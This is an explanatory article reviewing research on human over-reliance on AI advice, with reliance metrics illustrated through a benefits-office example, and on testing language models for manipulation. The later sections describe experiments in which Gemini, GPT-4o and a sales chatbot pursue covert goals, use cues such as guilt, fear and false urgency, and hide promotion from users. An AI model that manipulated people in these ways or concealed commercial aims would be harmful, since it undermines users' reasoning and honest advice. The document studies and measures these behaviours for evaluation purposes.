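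Few people are experts on turtles in animated films, but Ruth has ten years of experience with drivers' claims. The best evidence on experts comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the AI.

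If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice the average. But every doctor in the trial had AI, so the trial cannot show whether those with bad advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline. The review also cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

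An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the clearest comparison of experienced and inexperienced readers. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The two groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so an employer who looked only at those results would have missed the difference in how they handled wrong advice.

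In these studies the researchers chose the errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) instead used mistakes that an AI system made by itself. Forty-six doctors who treat skin conditions answered 16 questions each, then saw the AI's answers with passages from the medical literature and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

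In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them. They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited passages supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing, so a doctor who was already half persuaded may have read the passages more generously. Still, an assistant that quotes the benefits manual to Ruth could make her less careful if the quotation is on the right subject but doesn't settle the point.

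The same doctors also ignored some good advice, switching to the AI's answer only 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right. *AI Consilium (2026)* describes an earlier randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. Experts' apparent resistance to bad advice may therefore partly reflect a general preference for their own opinions.

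Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)* changed their minds less often. They judged whether a measurement from tissue samples was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they gave up a correct first judgement because of wrong advice 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one because of right advice 29 times. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it can't be compared with the rates for wrong advice alone. Time pressure didn't change this rate but made the resulting errors larger, which roughly fits what Shaw and Nave found with their timer.

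Expertise clearly helps, but in none of these studies did it make people safe.

### Artificial tasks and old models

Answering puzzles and film trivia is very different from assessing a benefits claim, where a mistake can leave someone unable to pay their rent. The medical trials only partly address this problem, because most of them also used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested AI suggestions during simulated spoken consultations, makes the same criticism of earlier research.

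A trial with real patients is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' clinical notes from consultations with and without the chatbot. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, and the researchers found no sign that doctors were copying the AI's assessments. But the comparison does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

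*Looks Fine to Me (2026)* interviewed users of AI agents, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake. Some did so deliberately, since carefully checking a trivial task wastes time, but in other cases they didn't notice at the time that they had stopped checking. Laboratory studies could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often people accept wrong advice outside the lab. Participants may check less because they have little reason to care about the puzzles, or more because they don't have other work waiting.

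The age of the models matters less than it might seem. GPT-4o is old, but Shaw and Nave chose its answers to the puzzles, so people were reacting to a fluent wrong answer that a newer model could also produce. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but often got the others right. Newer models still make such mistakes, but less often, and the experiments provide the weakest evidence about how people respond when mistakes are infrequent.

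### When errors become rare

The assistants in these experiments were wrong far more often than people would tolerate in a product they bought. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, the suggestions shown to radiologists nearly a third of the time, and the film advice almost always. Researchers plant many errors so that each participant sees a few.

People may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure (2026)* summarises older research finding that machine operators check an automated system less as its failure rate drops. People also miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI (2026)*, individual data labellers missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were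 targets.

People rely less on an AI tool when they see it make more errors, but perhaps not by much. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that made one, three or five mistakes while drawing ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent prize for success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool had kept working as well as in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. People who saw few errors therefore relied on the tool more than others did, but less than its record justified. They may have doubted their own ability to write instructions for it.

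*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation (2026)* reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), about as rarely as one would hope for in practice. Pathologists adopted the AI's error and lost accuracy as a result in 12 of those 120 observations (10%). They did far better than the radiologists who faced frequent errors, which counts against the idea that rare errors always lead people to stop checking the AI's advice. However, the tasks were different, and the pathologists knew their own field well.

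People might make fewer wrong decisions overall with a more accurate assistant, even if they stopped checking its advice. If an assistant is wrong in 30 of 100 claims and caseworkers accept 40% of its errors, 12 claims go wrong. If a better assistant is wrong in 2 of 100 claims and caseworkers accept everything, only 2 go wrong. But nobody would protect the claimants in those two cases or catch a false rule that an outsider had planted in the assistant's sources. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

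If the office tested this itself, it would have to follow 2,000 claims to observe 40 wrong recommendations at an error rate of 2%. It could plant extra errors in the ordinary workload, a few each month so that caseworkers don't become suspicious, but someone would have to intercept each planted error before a decision letter reached a claimant like Daniel.

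## Scoring reliance on AI

Suppose the benefits office has run such a test. A panel of senior staff picked 100 old claims and agreed on the right decision for each. Ruth approved or refused every claim by herself, then decided again after seeing the assistant's recommendation. The table shows her results, which are made up for this example.

| First answers | Claims | What Ruth did next |
|---|---|---|
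| Ruth and the assistant both right | 74 | Kept her answer every time |
| Ruth wrong, assistant right | 16 | Switched in 12 |
| Ruth right, assistant wrong | 6 | Kept her answer in 2 |
| Both wrong | 4 | Kept her answer every time |

Ruth got 80 claims right alone and 88 with the assistant, so it helped her. But the assistant alone would have got 90 right, and she gave up four correct decisions because of it. Depending on how the office scores her choices, it could conclude that she relies on the assistant too much or too little.

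### Trust scores and agreement rates

Asking Ruth how far she relies on the assistant would be easy, but her answer couldn't show whether she handled a claim well, because people's trust in an AI system can differ from how much they rely on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's answers to questions like this with how often they followed an AI system's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less reliance. A questionnaire may still help to identify who is at risk.

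Agreement rates at least describe behaviour, but they don't distinguish good reliance from bad. Ruth's final decision matched the assistant's recommendation in 94 of the 100 claims, including 78 where she had already reached the same answer. They initially disagreed on the other 22 claims, where the assistant was right 16 times and wrong 6 times. A colleague with the same first answers who switched only when the assistant was right would also agree with it 94 times, yet he would get 96 claims right. Measuring how often people switch when they disagree doesn't distinguish the two either, because both switched in 16 of 22 disagreements.

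### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

To tell two such people apart, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two scores, both of which need a first answer:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

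Ruth scores 12/16, or 75%, on relative AI reliance and 2/6, or 33%, on relative self-reliance. Her colleague scores 100% on both. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer scores 100% and 0%. The skin doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study, who also answered before seeing the AI's answer, scored about 64% and 65%, so they ignored good advice about as often as they gave in to bad advice.

An office needs both scores because a change to the software can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case. But they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

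A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The explanations seem to have made people slightly more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong, which raises a combined score whenever most of the advice is right.

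Both scores leave out claims where Ruth and the assistant started with the same answer, because nobody can tell whose judgement she relied on. This excludes the four claims that both got wrong, even though those claimants received the wrong decision. These claims may also matter for reliance, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

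Published "overreliance" rates are also hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three competing views of what appropriate reliance means. Ruth gave up four right answers. The review's appendix divides by all her disagreements with the assistant, which gives an overreliance rate of 18% (4 of 22). Dividing by only the cases where she was right and the assistant was wrong gives 67% (4 of 6). An older approach counts every wrong recommendation that matches her final decision, including the four claims she had already got wrong, which gives 80% (8 of 10).

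For numerical advice, researchers often use the weight of advice, a formula that the same appendix prints upside down. The usual version is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If Ruth estimates Daniel's monthly profit at £1,000, then settles on £1,450 after the assistant suggests £1,600, the weight is 450/600, or 0.75. This measures how far she moved towards the assistant's figure, whether or not that figure was right.

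### Telling good advice from bad

Ruth might accept wrong advice because she can't tell it from right advice, or because she accepts nearly everything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that a person finds each piece of advice more or less convincing and accepts any advice that is convincing enough to pass some threshold. It also assumes that how convincing the advice seems follows one bell curve for right advice and another for wrong advice, with equal widths but a higher average for right advice.

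Let H be the share of right advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A person with zero sensitivity can't tell right advice from wrong. A negative c means the person is generally inclined to accept advice.

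In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The z-scores of these shares are 1.45 and 0.83, which give a low sensitivity of about 0.62 and a strong bias towards accepting, about −1.14. If a warning made people suspicious enough to remove this bias but didn't improve their sensitivity, they would accept about 62% of the right answers and 38% of the wrong ones. They would avoid many errors but also reject about a third of the good advice they now accept. To reject more wrong answers without losing good advice, they would have to get better at telling the two apart.

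The 0.62 is only approximate because Shaw and Nave collected no first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a group without AI in place of first answers, and divides the change in people's answers by the largest change the advice could have caused. In Study 1, right advice raised accuracy from 45.8% to 71.0%, which is 46% of the possible rise. Wrong advice lowered it to 31.5%, which is 31% of the possible fall.

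Those two shares give a sensitivity of about 0.40, and the bias towards accepting disappears, mainly because the shares cover every puzzle, including the nearly half on which people never asked the chatbot. So 0.40 describes everybody who could have asked for advice, while 0.62 describes only those who did. The shares also give rough estimates of relative AI reliance (46%) and relative self-reliance (69%), provided that correct advice rarely turns people away from a correct answer and wrong advice rarely leads them to one.

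Small samples make all these scores unstable. Ruth's sensitivity across her 22 disagreements is 0.24, but it would have been 0.67 if she had kept one more right answer. Her perfect colleague's sensitivity is infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to each count and one to each total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) did to score how well people recognised AI teammates. An office with only a few wrong recommendations per person should pool its caseworkers' results and avoid ranking individuals.

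### Comparing people with an ideal user

Accepting wrong advice can be sensible. If nothing in the files shows which of a reliable assistant's recommendations are wrong, Ruth should accept them all, and her relative self-reliance will be zero. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that when errors follow no pattern, people should follow whichever does better on average, the human or the AI.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build their whole measure on it. They imagine an ideal user who sees the same case, the same first answer and the same AI recommendation as the real person. The ideal user also knows how often each is right in cases like this one, and chooses accordingly. They then compare three scores:

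baseline = score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better

benchmark = ideal user's score

loss = benchmark − person's score

The loss has two parts. Reliance loss is what the ideal user would lose if they had to accept the AI's answer in as many disagreements as the person did. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from accepting the AI's answer in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between benchmark and baseline so that results from different experiments can be compared.

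Suppose that 8 of Ruth's 22 disagreements involved self-employed claimants, and that the assistant was right in three of those eight and Ruth was right in five. In the other 14, the assistant was right 13 times. An ideal user would keep Ruth's answer for the self-employed and take the assistant's for everyone else. This would give 92 right decisions, compared with a baseline of 90 and Ruth's 88.

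Ruth accepted the assistant's answer 16 times and the ideal user accepts it 14 times, so she overrelies on it. But an ideal user who accepted two more answers would lose only half a claim on average. Ruth lost the other three and a half claims by switching in the wrong cases. Telling her that the assistant mishandles self-employed income could therefore help much more than telling her to trust it less.

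Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. People accepted the AI's answer more often than an ideal user would, but this did little harm compared with accepting it on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people overrely on the AI. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from the participants' opinions, and changing the interface could not have made the team much better than the AI alone.

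It is hard to estimate what an ideal user could know. If every case is unique, a model fitted to the results can reproduce the correct answer to each one, which sets the benchmark too high and makes the real participants look worse than they are. Guo and colleagues' main results use this benchmark, although they reached the same conclusions after grouping similar cases. Their ideal user also has to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. To give Ruth credit for leaving a claim open, the office would have to add that option and decide how to score it.

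### When the average improves

The office will also want to know how accurate an assistant has to be before it helps. Shaw and Nave's results allow a rough answer. If p is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, people with access to it should score:

accuracy = 71.0 × p + 31.5 × (1 − p)

People alone scored 45.8%, so the chatbot helps on average when p is above (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 0.36. It can be wrong on well over half of the puzzles and still raise the average. The table continues the calculation, with scores as percentages of right answers.

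| Chatbot alone | People with the chatbot | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 43 | 46 |
| 50 | 51 | 46 |
| 70 | 59 | 46 |
| 90 | 67 | 46 |

The pair beats both the chatbot and the person only when the chatbot is right between about 36% and 52% of the time. When the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the pair scores 67%, which is far better than people alone but far worse than the chatbot. Of the pair's 33 wrong answers in every 100, about 26 would be on puzzles that the chatbot got right, because the person didn't ask it or didn't accept its answer.

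This assumes that people would behave the same way whatever the chatbot's accuracy, which they probably wouldn't. People who noticed it was nearly always right would consult it more and question it less, and the pair's score would move towards 90%. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot's errors are spread randomly across puzzles, as they were in the experiment. A real assistant's errors may cluster on difficult or unusual cases, where people would also do worse alone.

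### Mistakes that many people share

If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, an employer who looked only at the average would see a gain of 21 points and miss that people still did 14 points worse than without the chatbot on the puzzles it got wrong. The average would rise because people would encounter fewer errors, not because they had become better at catching them.

People using the same assistant would also tend to make their remaining errors on the same cases, which makes a second opinion less useful. Suppose two caseworkers without AI each get 20% of claims wrong, independently, so both are wrong on 4% of claims. They are then given an assistant that is right on 95% of claims, and they follow all of its right advice and 80% of its wrong advice. Each is now wrong on only 4% of claims, a fall of four-fifths. But both are wrong on 3.2% of claims (5% × 0.8 × 0.8), a fall of only a fifth.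 If Ruth wrongly refuses Daniel's claim and a colleague with the same assistant reviews it, the colleague will repeat the mistake 80% of the time.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the same effect could occur across institutions, because many hospitals or public bodies may buy the same system and fail together. In their financial example, several trading systems misread the same news and cause a sudden crash. They describe the risk but don't estimate how often such failures happen. An office can look for shared errors in its own test by counting how many caseworkers get each claim wrong, which individual reliance scores don't show.

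### Overruling a system that is usually better

If the assistant gets 90 claims right and Ruth gets 88 with its help, the office might ask why she should be able to overrule it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

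The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One team tested this by using the same experimental design on different tasks, with AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was four points below the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

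Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, with only small human checks. Still, the new analysis reaches the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies, so better models have not by themselves removed the problem.

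In the update, human–AI combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments might explain this. In most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI both worked on the whole decision, and the person made the final choice. Ruth's office works the same way, which may be a poor arrangement.

Despite these averages, Ruth should overrule the assistant when her answer is more likely to be right in a particular case, for instance because Daniel has just shown her receipts that the assistant never received. A general feeling that she knows better is a poor reason if her record shows otherwise. An assistant that tells her when it is unsure would help her decide. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that people can sometimes do better with a less accurate AI whose confidence better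 indicates when it is wrong.

The best decision depends on how much harm each error would do, as well as how likely it is. Suppose the assistant recommends refusing Daniel's claim and has a 90% chance of being right, but a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrong approval. Refusing then has an expected harm of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and approving has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Ruth should approve the claim even though the assistant is probably right or, better still, ask for the receipts if that is easy. An accuracy score would usually count the approval as a mistake.

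People have the most reason to follow an AI when it is clearly better than they are at the task, its errors look random to them, and all errors are about equally serious. Under these conditions, an office should not count on routine human approval to make its decisions more accurate. It may still need a person for legal reasons or to answer to the claimant, but it should find another way to look for errors.

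### Faults in the measurements

Asking for a first answer may change the behaviour the office wants to measure. Ruth may think harder than usual, or defend her first answer because she has already committed to it. She also sees the advice every time, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could ignore the chatbot and often did. Yet 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this two-step method.

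The evidence is mixed on how much asking people for a first answer affects their final decisions. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered first and those who saw the AI's prediction immediately. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the study and found that an ideal user's scores differed between the two groups. They think the original conclusion should be re-examined. An office could check by asking a random half of its caseworkers for first answers. If the two halves make different final decisions, asking has had an effect.

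Many decisions also lack an answer key. Ruth's test depends on the senior staff who marked the claims, and if they used the same assistant, the key would contain its errors. Successful appeals are a poor substitute because they don't reveal claims that were wrongly approved. Personal advice may have no correct answer.

Reliance on chatbots is also harder to score because they seldom give one recommendation to accept or reject. Ruth might adopt the assistant's reasoning but reject its conclusion, or use its first draft and rewrite half of it over several exchanges. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the AI's text survives in the final version, tracking reliance through the conversation, and recording whether people open the sources. They also suggest judging reliance by whether the user reached their goal. But Ruth may have checked the text she copied, and she may miss her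 goal through bad luck. A record of whether she opened the bank statements is probably the most useful of these measures to the office, although it doesn't prove that she read them.

Finally, most studies test people once, on tasks that are not part of their job. Twenty of the studies in the review used lay people or online workers, and few tracked how reliance changed over time. Ruth's score in her first week with the assistant may not predict her score in her hundredth, when she has got used to clicking "accept". The office would have to retest the same caseworkers with new claims to see whether their relative self-reliance falls.

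## Testing whether an AI system manipulates people

A reliance test can show that Ruth accepts wrong advice, but not whether the assistant pressured her to accept it. Suppose the assistant recommends its supplier's paid identity check for Daniel. It might point out that his claim and his bank statements give different surnames, which is a good reason to check. Or it might write that any fraud would be on her conscience. Ruth might buy the check in either case, so to detect manipulation the office has to look at how the assistant persuaded her as well as what she did.

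*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team, 2026) counts influence as harmful manipulation only if it deliberately undermines a person's reasoning. Rational persuasion instead offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to examine them. On this view, manipulation is always a process harm, even if the person ignores it. It is also an outcome harm if it works and leaves the person worse off. The appeal to Ruth's conscience is a process harm whether or not she buys the check.

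Nobody can observe whether a model does something deliberately, so the team measured things it could count:

propensity = replies with at least one manipulative cue ÷ all replies

efficacy = odds of the intended change with the AI ÷ odds of it without the AI

The odds are the number of people who changed divided by the number who didn't, so an efficacy of 1 means the AI made no difference. Propensity is much easier to measure, because a developer needs only the model's replies. If propensity predicted efficacy, developers would have little need to test models on people.

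### The Gemini 3 Pro study

The team recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the policy task, participants considered a national issue, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary £1,000 or similar sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects. Everyone rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after.

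The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a covert goal, such as winning them over to the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative cues, a condition the researchers call explicit steering. Another group talked to a version that had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The control group read information cards that also favoured one side.

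Participants could then sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. They could also give up part of a small cash bonus by donating it to a campaign group, putting it into their chosen investments or exchanging it for a trial of the supplement. They learned afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The table shows the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the team's counts. People who already leaned toward the AI's side counted as "hardened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

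| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: hardened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: hardened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
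| Health: hardened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 327 switched to the steered model's choice and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. Efficacy is the ratio of these odds, 3.4, but people were less than twice as likely to switch with the model (65%) as with the cards (35%).

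People's decisions about money shifted less than their opinions did. The finance measure is also loose, because it counts anyone who staked the bonus, including people who ignored the AI's advice and backed the other fund.

### More manipulation, similar results

A separate language model judged whether Gemini's replies in the policy task contained any of eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, turning the user against an out-group, raising doubts about the people and institutions around the user, raising doubts about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a covert goal.

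At a rate of 8.8% per reply, about 37% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one cue if cues appeared at random. Everyone who talked to Gemini had at least five exchanges. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share is likely lower.

Steering more than tripled the rate of cues in the policy task but made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes there. Across all three tasks, it made a significant difference to three of the twelve outcomes: hardening in finance and both belief measures in health. The comparison is imperfect because the unsteered model was also told to be honest. Even so, a developer who cuts the number of cues by two-thirds can't assume that the model has become less influential.

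People were less likely to move in the direction the AI was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on institutions. These correlations are weak, and the cause may run the other way, since a model might turn to guilt when someone is already resisting.

### Choosing the comparison

The figures in the table measure persuasion of every kind, because an honest argument in the conversation could have changed someone's mind just as a manipulative cue could. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The control group read cards and had no conversation, so some of the effect may come from conversation itself. To isolate manipulation, a tester would need another group that talks to an AI arguing for the same side openly and honestly.

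The health task shows how much the measured effect depends on the control condition. People who already preferred a supplement were less likely to strengthen that preference after talking to the unsteered Gemini model than after reading the cards (50% compared with 58%, an odds ratio of 0.73). However, the health cards were written as reviews from a focus group and changed more minds than the cards in the other tasks, so they set a higher baseline. People also found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. A low efficacy score can therefore mean that the model is harmless, that it is dull, or that the cards are unusually persuasive.

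Results also differed between countries. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants hardened their views less often but were more willing to act and to give up money. The researchers sensibly conclude that findings from one place may not hold in another. However, their country comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, and the policies also differed by country. The comparisons show that Indian participants behaved differently in the experiment, but not whether Gemini manipulated them more or less easily.

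A benefits office in Birmingham should therefore be wary of a supplier's certificate based on a test of investment advice in another country. The team recommends testing a model in each high-stakes field where people will use it.

### A hidden goal may be enough

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a control closer to honest help. They asked 233 people to imagine themselves in three situations each. Some had to buy products, such as a fitness tracker, and others had to deal with emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For the tracker, the harmful options included a product that didn't exist and one with a costly subscription.

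People rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. A neutral version of the model was set up to serve the user. A manipulative version was set up to score points, with 100 for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same scoring and a list of psychological tactics.

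| Decision | Neutral AI | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The table gives the share of decisions in which people shifted to a harmful option. The neutral figure for purchases comes from the paper's results section; its abstract gives 35.8%, which doesn't fit the effect sizes. Those use Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions:

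h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For the hidden goal, h was 0.68 in both kinds of decision. The list of tactics did not detectably increase these rates.

These gaps combine the harm done by the AI with a hidden goal and the loss of the help that the neutral AI gave. The neutral AI moved 31.7% of purchase decisions to the good option, compared with 5.3% for the AI with a hidden goal. There was no group without an AI, so the size of each effect is unknown. The products were also imaginary, so a bad choice had no real consequences for participants.

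Sabour and colleagues and the DeepMind team used different methods but reached a similar conclusion, that telling a model how to manipulate people makes little difference once it has a covert goal. For Ruth's office, the supplier's instructions to the assistant may matter more than the tone of its replies.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how a chatbot's covert goal affected a real choice by letting 2,012 regular readers pick an e-book to keep. A computer had randomly marked one book in five as "sponsored", so people with no steering should have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They did so 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot instructed to promote those books. When the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing,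 the figure fell to 40.7%, but people became much worse at identifying the promoted books, with their score dropping from 17.9% to 9.5%. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

The chatbot seems to have harmed the process of choosing but done little harm to the outcome, at least for a free e-book. Readers could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had steered kept it about as often as the rest. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points.

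Random sponsorship means testers don't have to agree on which sentences are manipulative, because honest advice would not favour books that a computer picked by chance. The benefits office could adapt the idea by describing two equally good identity checks to its assistant and then swapping the suppliers' names. If the assistant recommends the same supplier after the swap, it is favouring that supplier.

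### How far chatbots move people

Most persuasion experiments measure how much a chatbot can influence people, without distinguishing fair methods from unfair ones. They are still useful here because they indicate how much a model can influence people mainly by argument.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, tested 19 language models in conversations with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. The models moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some well-known techniques, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word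 message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. This difference supports the suspicion that DeepMind's cards were an easy control to beat.

In these experiments, information about the person added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses, but how much tailoring adds to persuasion isn't settled. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues think different ways of personalising messages may explain part of the disagreement.

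The "facts" in these conversations were checkable claims, true or false. When told to concentrate on information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Yet telling a model to fabricate evidence did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. Lin and colleagues also found that AI persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

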